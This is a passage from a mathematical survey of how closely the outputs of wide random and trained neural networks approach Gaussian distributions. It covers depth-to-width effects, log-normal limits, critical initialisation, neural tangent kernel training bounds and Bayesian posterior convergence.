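In deeper ReLU networks, skewness in the hidden weights also changes the output variance. Suppose a ReLU network has two hidden layers of width 1,000, and the weights between them are exponential, shifted to mean zero. The neurons of the second hidden layer then have a skewness of about 0.14. ReLU keeps only their positive values, so the average of $\sigma(z)^2$ exceeds its Gaussian value, and the output variance is about 3.8 percent above the limit. This excess is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and remains when the last layer's weights are Gaussian.

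Lattice structure is the other real source of an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, as in the network with weights of $\pm1$ in both layers. Adding a Gaussian bias of fixed variance to the output makes the lattice error exponentially small in the width, because the lattice spacing shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ while the bias stays the same size.

The rate $1/\sqrt n$ is therefore the right one for a theorem that covers all weight distributions. Celli reports that Klukowski had already found it sharp in $W_2$ for general weights, in networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation. For symmetric weights, convergence is faster than this when a Gaussian bias or a continuous hidden layer removes the lattice effect. Both methods bound the third-order Taylor remainder by its absolute size, so they keep a term that averages to zero.

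The Lindeberg exchange could recover the faster rate when the weights are symmetric. Symmetric weights match the Gaussian's third moment as well as its first two, so the third-order terms of each swap also cancel. Each swap then adds an error of order $n^{-2}$, and a whole layer adds an error of order $1/n$. With Gaussian biases, a finite fourth moment and a fourth bounded derivative of the activation, the argument should give a rate of $1/n$ in total variation at any fixed depth, but Giovagnini and colleagues do not carry it out.

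## How the error grows with depth

The $C/n$ bound of Favaro and colleagues holds at any fixed depth, but its constant may grow with the depth $L$, so it gives no guarantee when depth and width increase together. For ReLU networks without biases, we can calculate the effect of depth exactly.

### An exact formula for ReLU networks

Take $C_W=2$ and scale the input so that the first-layer neurons are standard Gaussians. As before, $A^{(\ell)}$ is the variance of a neuron in layer $\ell+1$ given layer $\ell$, so $A^{(0)}=1$ and $A^{(L)}=A$. Given layer $\ell-1$, the neurons of layer $\ell$ are independent Gaussians with variance $A^{(\ell-1)}$, so we can write them as $z_j=\sqrt{A^{(\ell-1)}}\,g_j$ with independent standard Gaussians $g_j$. Because $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for every positive $c$, the common factor comes out of the activation:

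$$A^{(\ell)}=A^{(\ell-1)}R_\ell,\qquad R_\ell=\frac{2}{n_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}\sigma(g_j)^2 .$$

The $g_j$ have the same distribution whatever happened in the earlier layers, so the factors $R_\ell$ are independent of each other. Each has the distribution of $A$ in a network with one hidden layer, with mean 1 and variance $5/n_\ell$. The conditional variance is therefore a product over layers, $A=R_1R_2\cdots R_L$. Its mean is 1 and its second moment is the product of the terms $1+5/n_\ell$, which gives

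$$V=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac5{n_\ell}\Big)-1 .$$

With equal widths, $V=(1+5/n)^L-1\approx e^{5L/n}-1$. The quantity that matters is the ratio of depth to width.

When $V$ is small, it is approximately $5\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell$. Sho Yaida derived this sum in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019) and compared the resulting output distribution with the outputs of a million random networks with two hidden layers of widths $n$ and $2n$. The prediction matched the simulated departures from the Gaussian. A single narrow layer can dominate the sum. Ten layers of width 1,000 give $V=0.051$, and narrowing one of them to 50 neurons raises $V$ to 0.15.

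The proven total variation bound $8V$ reaches 1 when $e^{5L/n}=9/8$, at $L/n\approx0.024$. For a network of width 1,000, this happens at a depth of 24, although the true distance to the Gaussian is only about 0.02. The bound $2\sqrt V$ from a single use of Stein's equation stays below 1 until $L/n\approx0.045$. With one hidden layer, $8V$ requires a width of 4,000 to guarantee an error of 0.01, while the leading term of the true distance reaches 0.01 at a width of 88. Both widths grow in proportion to the depth. The bound's large constant is a weakness of the proof, but the true distance also grows with $L/n$.

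### When depth and width grow together

Suppose that $L$ and $n$ both go to infinity while $L/n$ approaches a constant $\xi$. The logarithm of $A$ is a sum of $L$ independent terms $\log R_\ell$. Since $\log(1+\delta)\approx\delta-\delta^2/2$, each term has mean about $-5/(2n)$ and variance about $5/n$. By the central limit theorem, $\log A$ approaches a Gaussian with mean $-5\xi/2$ and variance $5\xi$. Taking the square root of $A$ halves the logarithm, so the output converges to

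$$Z_1\exp\!\Big(-\frac{5\xi}4+\sqrt{\frac{5\xi}4}\,Z_2\Big),$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. The second factor is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is Gaussian. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, states this limit for ReLU and related activations.

For any $\xi>0$ the limit is not Gaussian, so the distance between the output and any Gaussian stays above a positive constant, however wide the network is. No valid upper bound on this distance can therefore go to zero. The table gives the proven bounds and the total variation distance in the limit, calculated by numerical integration.

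| $L/n$ | $V$ | Bound $8V$ | Bound $2\sqrt V$ | Distance to the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.009 |
| 0.024 | 0.13 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 147 | 1,179 | 24 | 0.43 |

At $L/n=1$ the output still has variance 1, but a few networks with very large outputs contribute much of it. The median of $\sqrt A$ is $e^{-1.25}\approx0.29$, so most networks produce outputs much smaller than the standard deviation of 1. The fourth moment is $3e^{5}\approx445$, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

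The error of the log-normal mixture can also be bounded. Apart from the rare networks where $A=0$, $\log A$ is a sum of independent terms, so the Berry–Esseen theorem applies to it. For wide layers, the Kolmogorov distance between $\log A$ and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is at most about $0.75/\sqrt L$. For $t>0$, the probability $P(F\le t)$ is the average of a function of $A$ that decreases from 1 to $1/2$, so the error for the output is at most half as large. With 100 layers of width 100, this bound is about 0.04, while the plain Gaussian is off by about 0.21.

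*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact output density at every finite width and depth. The density is a weighted sum with one term for each possible combination of active neuron counts in the hidden layers. The terms are Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions that is closed under the integrals needed to pass from one layer to the next. Two hidden layers of width 1,000 require a million terms. The formula also includes the probability $1-(1-2^{-n})^L$ that some layer is completely inactive and the output is exactly zero. This probability is negligible in wide networks, but it is 9 percent for 100 layers of width 10.

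Residual networks have skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2021) shows that with ReLU activations and a constant ratio of depth to width, these networks also have a log-Gaussian limit rather than a Gaussian one. In simulations, the Gaussian limit described even basic properties of standard residual networks poorly, while the log-Gaussian limit fitted them well.

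### Linear networks

A linear network, with $\sigma(t)=t$, shows that the effect does not come from the kink in ReLU. With $C_W=1$ and no biases, the factor $R_\ell$ is the average of $n_\ell$ squared standard Gaussians, whose variance is $2/n_\ell$. Hence

$$V=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac2{n_\ell}\Big)-1\approx e^{2L/n}-1,$$

and the joint limit is again a Gaussian times a log-normal factor, with 2 in place of 5. The coefficient is larger for ReLU because the number of active neurons is also random. For an activation with slope 1 on the positive side and slope $a$ on the negative side, Hanin's formula gives the coefficient

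$$\frac{6(1+a^4)}{(1+a^2)^2}-1,$$

provided that $C_W=2/(1+a^2)$. It is 5 for ReLU, 4.9 for $a=0.1$ and 3.1 for $a=0.5$.

For linear networks, the joint limit for several inputs and outputs is also known. Celli cites a theorem that the outputs converge to a mixture of Gaussians, meaning a Gaussian vector with a random covariance matrix. The mixture reduces to a single Gaussian when $L/n\to0$.

Depth can have this effect even when the weights are not Gaussian. Celli also cites a result for products of random matrices whose entries have symmetric distributions with no atoms and finite moments of every order. The Kolmogorov distance between the logarithm of the squared output norm and a Gaussian is of order $\big(\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell^2\big)^{1/5}$, where the sum includes the output dimension. When depth is proportional to width $n$, this is of order $n^{-1/5}$. The variance of that Gaussian depends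 on the fourth moment of the weights only through the first layer.

### Critical initialisation

The choice of $C_W$ and $C_b$ determines whether a deep network preserves the fluctuations of its early layers. Let $\chi_\parallel$ be the derivative of the limiting variance $K^{(\ell+1)}$ with respect to $K^{(\ell)}$. Hanin proves a recursion for the fourth cumulant that is equivalent to

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(A^{(\ell)}\big)=\frac{C_W^2\operatorname{Var}\big(\sigma(u)^2\big)}{n_\ell}+\chi_\parallel^2\,\operatorname{Var}\big(A^{(\ell-1)}\big)+O(n^{-2}),$$

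where $u$ is a Gaussian with variance $K^{(\ell)}$. Each layer adds new noise of order $1/n_\ell$ and multiplies the old noise by $\chi_\parallel^2$.

Another derivative, $\chi_\perp=C_W\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)^2]$, is the factor by which the mean squared difference between the outputs for two nearby inputs grows or shrinks in each layer. An initialisation is critical when the variance recursion has a fixed point at which $\chi_\parallel=\chi_\perp=1$. The variance then changes slowly with depth, and the outputs for nearby inputs neither merge nor move far apart. According to Hanin, deep fully connected networks without residual connections or normalisation are numerically stable enough to train only if their initialisation is critical.

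For ReLU the critical choice is $C_b=0$ and $C_W=2$. Without biases, changing $C_W$ alone leaves $V$ unchanged, because it multiplies every output by a constant. With $C_W=1.8$ and 50 hidden layers, for example, the output variance falls to 0.5 percent of its value at $C_W=2$. The total variation distance to a Gaussian of the same variance does not change, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks along with the output.

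For tanh, the critical choice is $C_b=0$ and $C_W=1$. The fixed point is then zero, and the variance decays slowly, like $1/(2L)$. Hanin shows that

$$V\approx\frac23\cdot\frac Ln$$

to leading order. The recursion explains the coefficient. When the neuron values are small, tanh is almost linear, so each layer adds relative noise of $2/n$, as in a linear network. The slight saturation of tanh then reduces the relative noise from layer $\ell$ by a factor of about $(\ell/L)^2$ by the time it reaches layer $L$. The average of this factor over all layers is one third.

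The tanh formula holds for large widths at each large depth, but its error terms may depend on $L$, so it is weaker than a joint limit. Hanin conjectures that every critical network has a limiting output distribution that depends only on $L/n$ and the activation. Derivatives are further from Gaussian than the output. For a critical tanh network, the derivative with respect to one input coordinate has a relative variance of about $\tfrac83L/n$, four times that of the output. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) also concludes that an analysis of derivatives has to treat depth and width jointly.

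Away from criticality, the error at one input can stay small at any depth. Take a ReLU network with $C_W=1$ and Gaussian biases of variance $C_b=0.5$. Now $A^{(\ell)}=0.5+0.5\,A^{(\ell-1)}R_\ell$, so each layer halves the earlier fluctuations before adding its own. The relative variance settles at about

$$V\approx\frac5n\cdot\frac{1/4}{1-1/4}=\frac{5}{3n},$$

and the total variation distance is at most about $13/n$ at every depth. However, $\chi_\perp$ is also one half. After 20 layers, the mean squared difference between the outputs at two nearby inputs is a million times smaller, and the network is close to a random constant function.

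Tanh networks with $C_W>1$ and no biases have the opposite problem. The variance settles at a positive fixed point with $\chi_\parallel<1$, so to leading order the error at one input remains of order $1/n$ as the depth grows. But $\chi_\perp>1$ at this fixed point, so nearby inputs move apart exponentially fast. For these activations, when the output at a single input stays close to Gaussian, the function is almost constant or extremely irregular.

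The step function, with $\sigma(t)=1$ for $t\ge0$ and $0$ otherwise, removes the noise from earlier layers. A neuron is positive with probability one half whatever its variance, so $\chi_\parallel=0$. Without biases, $V=1/n_L$, where $n_L$ is the width of the last hidden layer, and the depth has no influence. Celli proves a bound of order $1/\sqrt{n_L}$ for the step function, with or without biases. Without biases, the bound $8V$ improves this to $8/n_L$.

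### What the general theorems prove

Theorems for broad classes of activations and weights allow much less depth. The table lists how fast $L$ can grow, when all widths equal $n$, while the bound still goes to zero. It generously assumes that the unspecified constants in the Basteri–Trevisan and Balasubramanian–Ross results do not grow with depth.

| Result | Setting | Permitted depth |
|---|---|---|
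| Exact $V$ with the bound $8V$ | ReLU, $C_W=2$, no biases, Gaussian weights | $L/n\to0$ |
| Basteri and Trevisan, $W_2$ | Lipschitz, Gaussian weights; shown for ReLU with $C_W=2$ | $L$ below $\log_2 n$ |
| Balasubramanian and Ross, $W_1$ | Lipschitz, general weights | $L$ below $\log\log n/\log 6$ |
| Celli, Kolmogorov and $W_1$ | Lipschitz, general weights, Gaussian biases | $L$ of order $(\log n)^{1/3}$ |
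| Celli, Kolmogorov and $W_1$ | bounded Lipschitz, general weights, large bias variance | any depth |

In the bound of Basteri and Trevisan, as Celli quotes it, layer $\ell$ contributes an error of order $1/\sqrt{n_\ell}$, and every later layer multiplies this error by $\sqrt{C_W}$ times the largest slope of the activation. For critical ReLU the factor is $\sqrt2$ per layer, so with 20 hidden layers the first layer's error grows 724-fold. This growth comes from the proof, which compares coupled neurons of the finite and infinite networks using the Lipschitz inequality $|\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)|\le|a-b|$. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which both neurons are active. At a single input, the coupled neurons have the same sign, and half the time both are inactive and their outputs do not differ. The mean square of the difference is therefore half of what the inequality allows, which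 exactly cancels the factor $C_W=2$.

The exponent in Balasubramanian and Ross's bound, $(1/6)^L$, shrinks with depth because their proof smooths the test functions at every layer. For an activation with three bounded derivatives, the base would improve from $1/6$ to $1/2$, but the exponent for ten hidden layers would still be below 0.001. Celli's theorem gives $n^{-1/2}$ in the same distance at every fixed depth, so under its conditions depth itself cannot cause the exponent to shrink. Giovagnini and colleagues also keep the exponent at $1/2$ in $W_1$, but they do not specify how their constant depends on $L$.

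Celli tracks the constant explicitly. The error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac Ln}\;2^{R L^3}$$

for some constant $R$, if the high moments of the weights do not grow too fast. It goes to zero when $L$ is at most a small multiple of $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$. The cube root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly: at a width of one million, $(\tfrac12\log_2 n)^{1/3}$ is 2.2. This was nevertheless the first central limit theorem with growing depth for general Lipschitz activations and non-Gaussian weights.

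The full constant is also far too large for numerical use. For one hidden layer, standard Gaussian weights, $C_W=C_b=1$, an input with $\|x\|^2=n_0$, and an activation with $\sigma(0)=0$ and maximum slope 1, the bound exceeds $10^{79}/\sqrt n$, so it gives no information at widths below $10^{158}$. Celli notes that longer calculations would give much sharper constants, and attributes much of the constant's size to a general moment inequality that is far from optimal for Gaussian weights.

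For critical ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, a direct calculation by Celli replaces the exponential factor with a constant, and the Kolmogorov bound becomes about $79\sqrt{L/n}$ for the input scaling used above. The paper's introduction gives the order as $L/n$, but the bounds proved in the paper are of order $\sqrt{L/n}$. The remaining square root again comes from the method of proof, since the exact formula for $V$ and the bound $4V$ for the Kolmogorov distance give about $20L/n$ when $L/n$ is small.

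For bounded activations such as tanh, Celli proves a better general bound, of the order

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{r^{\,L-\ell}}{n_\ell}},\qquad r=\frac{6C_W}{\pi C_b}.$$

The steps of the proof give $C_W^2$ instead of $C_W$ in this ratio, but the two are equal at $C_W=1$. If $r<1$, the contributions of early layers decay geometrically, and the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ at any depth. If $r=1$, all layers contribute equally, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{L/n}$. If $r>1$, the bound grows exponentially with depth, and it is small only when the depth stays below about $\log n/\log r$.

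At $C_W=1$, the condition $r<1$ requires a bias variance above 1.91. The recursion for $\operatorname{Var}(A^{(\ell)})$ shows that this threshold is higher than necessary for tanh with Gaussian weights. In that case, $\chi_\parallel<1$ for every positive bias variance, so the network damps fluctuations from earlier layers, although only slowly when the biases are small. The exponential growth of the bound below this threshold is therefore an artefact of the proof here.

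Depth also makes the outputs at different inputs more correlated. In a critical ReLU network, one minus the correlation between the outputs at two inputs of equal length shrinks like $1/L^2$. For two perpendicular inputs, the limiting correlation is 0.87 after ten hidden layers and above 0.99 after a hundred. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix therefore tends to zero, and the constants in the theorems for vectors grow. Celli still obtains convergence in convex distance for depths of order $(\log n)^{1/3}$, provided the average slope of the activation satisfies an extra condition, which it does for ReLU. Hanin suggests that a useful joint limit for the whole random function would require rescaling distances between inputs as the depth grows, and leaves this as an open problem.

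## Networks after training

So far, the weights have been random and untrained. Now suppose we fix the training data, train many networks from independent random starting weights, and record each network's output at the same fixed input. These outputs still follow a probability distribution, which comes from the random initial weights.

The proofs rely on the output being Gaussian once the earlier layers are fixed, and training can break this property. The output remains Gaussian if gradient descent on a squared loss changes only the last layer, because, given the hidden layers, the trained last-layer weights are an affine function of their Gaussian starting values. The property fails if the hidden layer also trains, because the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights contains its outgoing weight and the errors on the training data, which depend on every weight in the network. After one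 step, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights therefore depend on each other, on the other neurons and on the data.

### Linearisation and the neural tangent kernel

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the distance to a Gaussian at every training time for networks with one hidden layer. Their network is

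$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,\sigma\big(z_j(x)\big),\qquad z_j(x)=\frac{v_j\cdot x}{\sqrt{n_0}},$$

where the $w_j$ and the entries of the $v_j$ start as independent standard Gaussians. At the start, this is the earlier network with $C_W=1$ and no biases. The training set has $M$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. The parameters follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, so the time $t$ corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. By the chain rule, the output changes as

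$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^M k_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

where $k_t(x,x')$ is the inner product of the gradients of $f_t(x)$ and $f_t(x')$ with respect to all the parameters. This function is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It determines how much an error at $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Here it equals

$$k(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{j}\sigma(z_j)\,\sigma(z_j')+\frac{x\cdot x'}{n_0}\,\frac1n\sum_{j}w_j^2\,\sigma'(z_j)\,\sigma'(z_j'),$$

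with $z_j=z_j(x)$ and $z_j'=z_j(x')$. The first part comes from training the $w_j$ and the second from training the $v_j$.

The kernel is useful in wide networks for two reasons. At initialisation it is an average over $n$ independent neurons, so it lies within order $1/\sqrt n$ of a fixed limit $k_\infty$. It also changes little during training, because no single weight moves far. Each parameter has a gradient of order $1/\sqrt n$ and moves by about that much, which changes the output by order $1/n$. Together, the $n$ neurons change the output by order one.

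The network therefore stays close to its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ in the parameters around their starting values. The linearised network has a constant kernel $k$, so we can solve its training equation exactly. In vector notation, with $X$ for the training inputs,

$$f^{\rm lin}_t(x)=f_0(x)-k(x,X)\,I_t(k)\,\big(f_0(X)-y\big),\qquad I_t(k)=\int_0^t e^{-k(X,X)s}\,ds .$$

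Replacing $k$ by $k_\infty$ and the initial network $f_0$ by its Gaussian limit $G_0$ gives $G_t(x)$. This is an affine function of a Gaussian process, so it is Gaussian at every time. Its mean is $k_\infty(x,X)I_t(k_\infty)y$.

For example, take the tanh activation and a single training input $x$ with $\|x\|^2=n_0$. Then $k_\infty(x,x)\approx0.86$, and the Gaussian output at this input has mean $(1-e^{-0.86t})\,y$ and variance $0.394\,e^{-1.72t}$. At $t=1$, the mean is about $0.58\,y$, and the variance has fallen from 0.394 to 0.071.

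### The bound at each training time

Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $k_\infty$ on the training inputs. For each new input $x$, the theorem of Mosig García and colleagues is

$$W_2\big(f_t(x),G_t(x)\big)^2\le r\left(\frac{a_1\log n}{\lambda^3\,n\,n_0}+\frac{a_2\,n_0\,(1+t^8)}{\lambda^{r}\,n^{r/4}}\right).$$

The number $r\ge5$ is adjustable, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on the data, the activation and $x$ but not on $n$, $n_0$ or $t$. At a fixed time, the distance itself is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. The activation must be bounded, with a bounded and Lipschitz derivative, which allows tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ must be positive, as it is for non-polynomial activations when the training inputs are in general position. The width must be large enough compared with $1/\lambda$ and the size of the data.

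The proof splits the initialisations into good and bad draws. In a good draw, the weights have ordinary sizes and the kernel is close enough to $k_\infty$ that its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda/2$. The training error then decays exponentially, the weights move only a short distance, and the linearisation error is small at all times. This gives the first term. In a bad draw, the kernel may have an eigenvalue near zero, and the available bound on the weights grows with $t$, which produces the factor $t^8$. Bad draws have a probability smaller than any power of $1/n$, so choosing a larger $r$ makes the second term negligible but increases the constant.

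Mosig García and colleagues conclude that the bound still vanishes when $t$ grows like any fixed power of $n$, but their printed proof does not quite support this. The theorem omits a term from the proof, which bounds the squared distance between the linearised network and $G_t$ at a new input by a constant times $(1+t^2)/n$. When this term is included, the bound vanishes only for times much shorter than $\sqrt n$. The factor $t^2$ appears because the proof replaces the training error by its initial value throughout. On good draws the error decays exponentially, and using this decay reduces the omitted term to order $1/n$ at all times, so the stated theorem should be recoverable.

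The constants are far too large for numerical use. For the tanh example with $n_0=1$, a label of zero and $r=5$, the first term, with the constant printed in the proof, stays above 1 until the width passes about 120 billion. The factor $1/n_0$ does not help much, because the constant $a_1$ contains the sum of the squared entries of all the training inputs, which grows in proportion to $n_0$ if the entries have a constant size.

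The rate is probably not sharp. Mosig García and colleagues note that the squared distance at initialisation is of order $1/n^2$, and they expect that the linearisation error can be estimated better. A Taylor expansion supports this. The second-order term is a sum of $n$ terms of size $n^{-3/2}$, so bounding each by its absolute value gives $1/\sqrt n$, as in the proof. But each term contains an odd power of the outgoing weight $w_j$, whose sign is random, so the terms largely cancel and their sum is of order $1/n$.

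Their experiments agree with the theorem but cannot determine the convergence rate. In the first, they trained 100 sigmoid networks of width 700 and another 100 of width 1,000 on two data points for 20,000 steps, and plotted them against the 95 percent band of $G_t$. In the second, they trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256 on one data point up to $t=10$. The measured $W_2$ distance fell with the width, roughly as a power law. They estimate the sampling noise in the squared distance at $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, up to a constant, and conclude that widths up to about 650 are usable. This assumes that the true squared distance is of order $\log n/n$. If it is of order $1/n^2$, only widths well below 10 are usable at the same noise level.

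In the earlier paper *Wide Neural Networks*, Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2023) prove a bound that does not depend on time. They also study one hidden layer, with independent initial weights that need not be Gaussian. For all $t\ge0$, the Prokhorov distance between the network's output and the trained Gaussian process is at most a constant times $(\log n)^{1+\varepsilon}/\sqrt n$, where $\varepsilon>0$ can be arbitrarily small. A Prokhorov distance of at most $\rho$ means that we can construct the two outputs together so that they differ by more than $\rho$ with probability at most $\rho$. Bad draws of the initial weights therefore affect this distance only through their probability, whereas $W_2$ also depends on how far the network drifts in those draws.

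Neither distance controls the shape of the output distribution late in training. At a training input with label zero, the linearised output is $e^{-kt}f_0$ and the Gaussian approximation is $e^{-k_\infty t}G_0$. Both tend to zero, so the distance between them does too. But their ratio contains the factor $e^{-(k-k_\infty)t}$, where $k-k_\infty$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Once $t$ is comparable to $\sqrt n$, this factor varies substantially between networks, and the rescaled output is far from Gaussian in total variation, although the output itself is by then exponentially close to its label.

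### Training as Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is a second sense of training. Instead of moving the weights, it reweights the population of random networks, giving more weight to those that fit the data. The two senses meet in one case. If gradient flow trains only the last layer, $k_\infty$ reduces to the covariance $K$ of the initial Gaussian process. As $t\to\infty$, the variance of $G_t(x)$ becomes

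$$K(x,x)-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x),$$

which is the posterior variance in Gaussian process regression without noise. When both layers train, the two kernels differ, and the limit of gradient flow is generally not a Bayesian posterior.

In the general Bayesian case, let $Z$ be the vector of network outputs at the training inputs and any new inputs, and let $G$ be its Gaussian limit. The likelihood $\mathcal L(z)\ge0$ measures how well the outputs $z$ fit the labels. The posterior probability of an event $B$ is $\mathbb{E}[1_B(Z)\mathcal L(Z)]/\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L(Z)]$, where $1_B$ is the indicator of $B$. Replacing $Z$ with $G$ gives the posterior probability for the Gaussian limit.

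A prior bound passes to the posterior in a few lines if $\mathcal L$ never exceeds some number $S$. Let $q$ be the posterior probability of $B$ for the network, and consider the function $h=(1_B-q)\mathcal L$. By the definition of $q$, $\mathbb{E}[h(Z)]=0$. The posterior probability of $B$ under the Gaussian, minus $q$, is $\mathbb{E}[h(G)]/\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L(G)]$. Since $h$ takes values in an interval of length $S$, exchanging $G$ for $Z$ changes its average by at most $S\,d_{TV}(Z,G)$. Hence

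$$d_{TV}\big(Z_{\rm post},G_{\rm post}\big)\le\frac{S}{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L(G)]}\;d_{TV}(Z,G).$$

Celli and Peccati prove a theorem of this type for networks of any fixed depth. Their entropy method bounds the prior distance by $D/n$, and for a bounded, continuous likelihood they obtain

$$d_{TV}\big(Z_{\rm post},G_{\rm post}\big)\le\frac{D\,S}{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L(G)]}\left(1+\frac{S}{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L(Z)]}\right)\frac1n .$$

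The short argument above shows that the factor in parentheses, which is at least 2, is unnecessary. Predictions at new inputs converge at the same $1/n$ rate if the limiting covariances are invertible on the training and new inputs together. The theorem also covers data about the function's derivatives. Celli and Peccati report that Hron and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that the posteriors converge, without giving a rate, and that Trevisan had obtained the rate $1/n$ in $W_1$ for Lipschitz likelihoods.

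The factor $S/\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L(G)]$ is large when the data are unlikely under the prior. For example, if each output has prior variance 1 and we observe one label of zero with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the factor is $\sqrt{101}\approx10$. With ten such observations at inputs whose outputs are nearly independent, it is about $10^{10}$. The bound is therefore useful for a small, fixed data set and a growing width, but not for a data set that grows with the network.

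The true posterior error can be much smaller than the bound. For the earlier ReLU network with one hidden layer and width 1,000, the leading term of the prior distance at one input is 0.00088, and the bound after one observation is 0.0088. The density correction from the single-output calculation gives a posterior distance of about 0.00002 at the observed input. The observation confines the output to a narrow range around zero, where the correction is almost constant and cancels when we normalise the posterior.

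### Networks that learn features

In the gradient-flow theorems, the values of the hidden neurons barely change, and the network fits the data by recombining features present at initialisation. This is known as the lazy regime. Yang and Hu showed that networks with the usual scalings cannot learn features in the infinite-width limit. Practical networks do learn them, and *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) gives finite width and larger training steps as plausible reasons. According to the literature review in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), finite-width deviations from the fixed-kernel limit accumulate within a few training steps.

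The mean-field scaling divides the sum over neurons by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, which permits feature learning. Each weight has to move by order one to change the output. The kernel also changes by order one, so linearisation fails. Theorems for this scaling show that the empirical distribution of the neurons' parameters approaches a deterministic path as $n$ grows. The output is deterministic to leading order, and its fluctuations around its deterministic limit are Gaussian and of order $1/\sqrt n$.

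In *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026) identify this Gaussian for networks with one hidden layer trained by stochastic gradient descent on fresh data. Its variance has one part from the random initial weights and another from the random training samples, and computing both requires solving an equation backwards in time along the deterministic path. To check the formula, they trained 20,000 tanh networks of width 2,000 on a noisy cubic function, for 20,000 steps each. The predicted variance agreed well with the measured variance across the input range. The comparison did not test the Gaussian shape or the speed of convergence.

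*Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) extends the limit to differentiable functions of the parameter distribution, such as the loss. *On a Central Limit Theorem and Sanov's principle for quantum neural networks* (2026) has a similar limit for mixtures of quantum networks. None of these limit theorems gives a rate of convergence.

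Other recent work gives explicit error bounds but compares the network with its deterministic limit. For example, *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities* (2026) bounds the probability of large deviations from the mean-field limit, with constants that do not worsen during training. Such a bound limits the size of the fluctuations but does not show that they are nearly Gaussian.

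The closest result to a quantitative central limit theorem for networks whose weights change during training is in *Conservative SPDEs as fluctuating mean field limits of stochastic gradient descent* (Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi, 2022). They approximate the training of a shallow network by a stochastic partial differential equation that retains the noise of gradient descent, and prove a central limit theorem with an optimal rate for the solutions of such equations. The theorem applies to the approximating equation, so it does not by itself give a bound for the output of a network with $n$ neurons.

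Yang and Hu's maximal-update parameterisation generalises the mean-field scaling to deep networks and keeps feature learning in the infinite-width limit. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) derives limiting training dynamics for very deep networks that learn features. Its finite-width rate, however, holds only at initialisation and concerns the coupling between the forward and backward passes. There appears to be no proven bound on the distance between the output of a trained deep network and a Gaussian once its weights have moved far from initialisation.

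## Random inputs to a network with fixed weights

A network in use has fixed weights and receives many inputs, so the random-input law describes its behaviour. The bounds so far are on the random-weight law, and such a bound at one input gives no information about any single network.

Suppose a model ignores its input and outputs a bias $b$, drawn once from a standard Gaussian. The output at any input is exactly Gaussian over many such models, but one model's output is constant over its inputs, so its total variation distance from every Gaussian with positive variance is 1. The theorem of Favaro and colleagues allows Gaussian biases, so a network with $C_b=1$ and a tiny positive $C_W$ satisfies its assumptions while behaving almost like this model.

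In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the physics terms "quenched" for an average over inputs at fixed weights and "annealed" for an average over the choice of weights. They estimate the quenched mean directly from the weights, as a later section describes.

### An inequality that works in one direction

Let $P_\theta$ be the random-input law of the network with weights $\theta$. Drawing both the weights and the input at random gives the pooled law $\bar P=\mathbb{E}_\theta[P_\theta]$. An average of errors cannot exceed the average of their absolute values, so

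$$d(\bar P,G)\le\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[d(P_\theta,G)\big]$$

in Kolmogorov, convex or total variation distance. If 95 percent of networks are within 0.01 of the same Gaussian, the pooled law is within 0.06 of it. When all inputs have the same length and the first-layer weights are Gaussian, the random-weight law is the same at every input by rotational symmetry, so it equals the pooled law. Inputs whose entries are all $\pm1$ meet this condition.

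The networks must share the same mean and variance. If half of them have Gaussian outputs with variance 0.5 and the other half have Gaussian outputs with variance 1.5, the pooled distribution is not Gaussian, because its fourth moment is 3.75 instead of 3.

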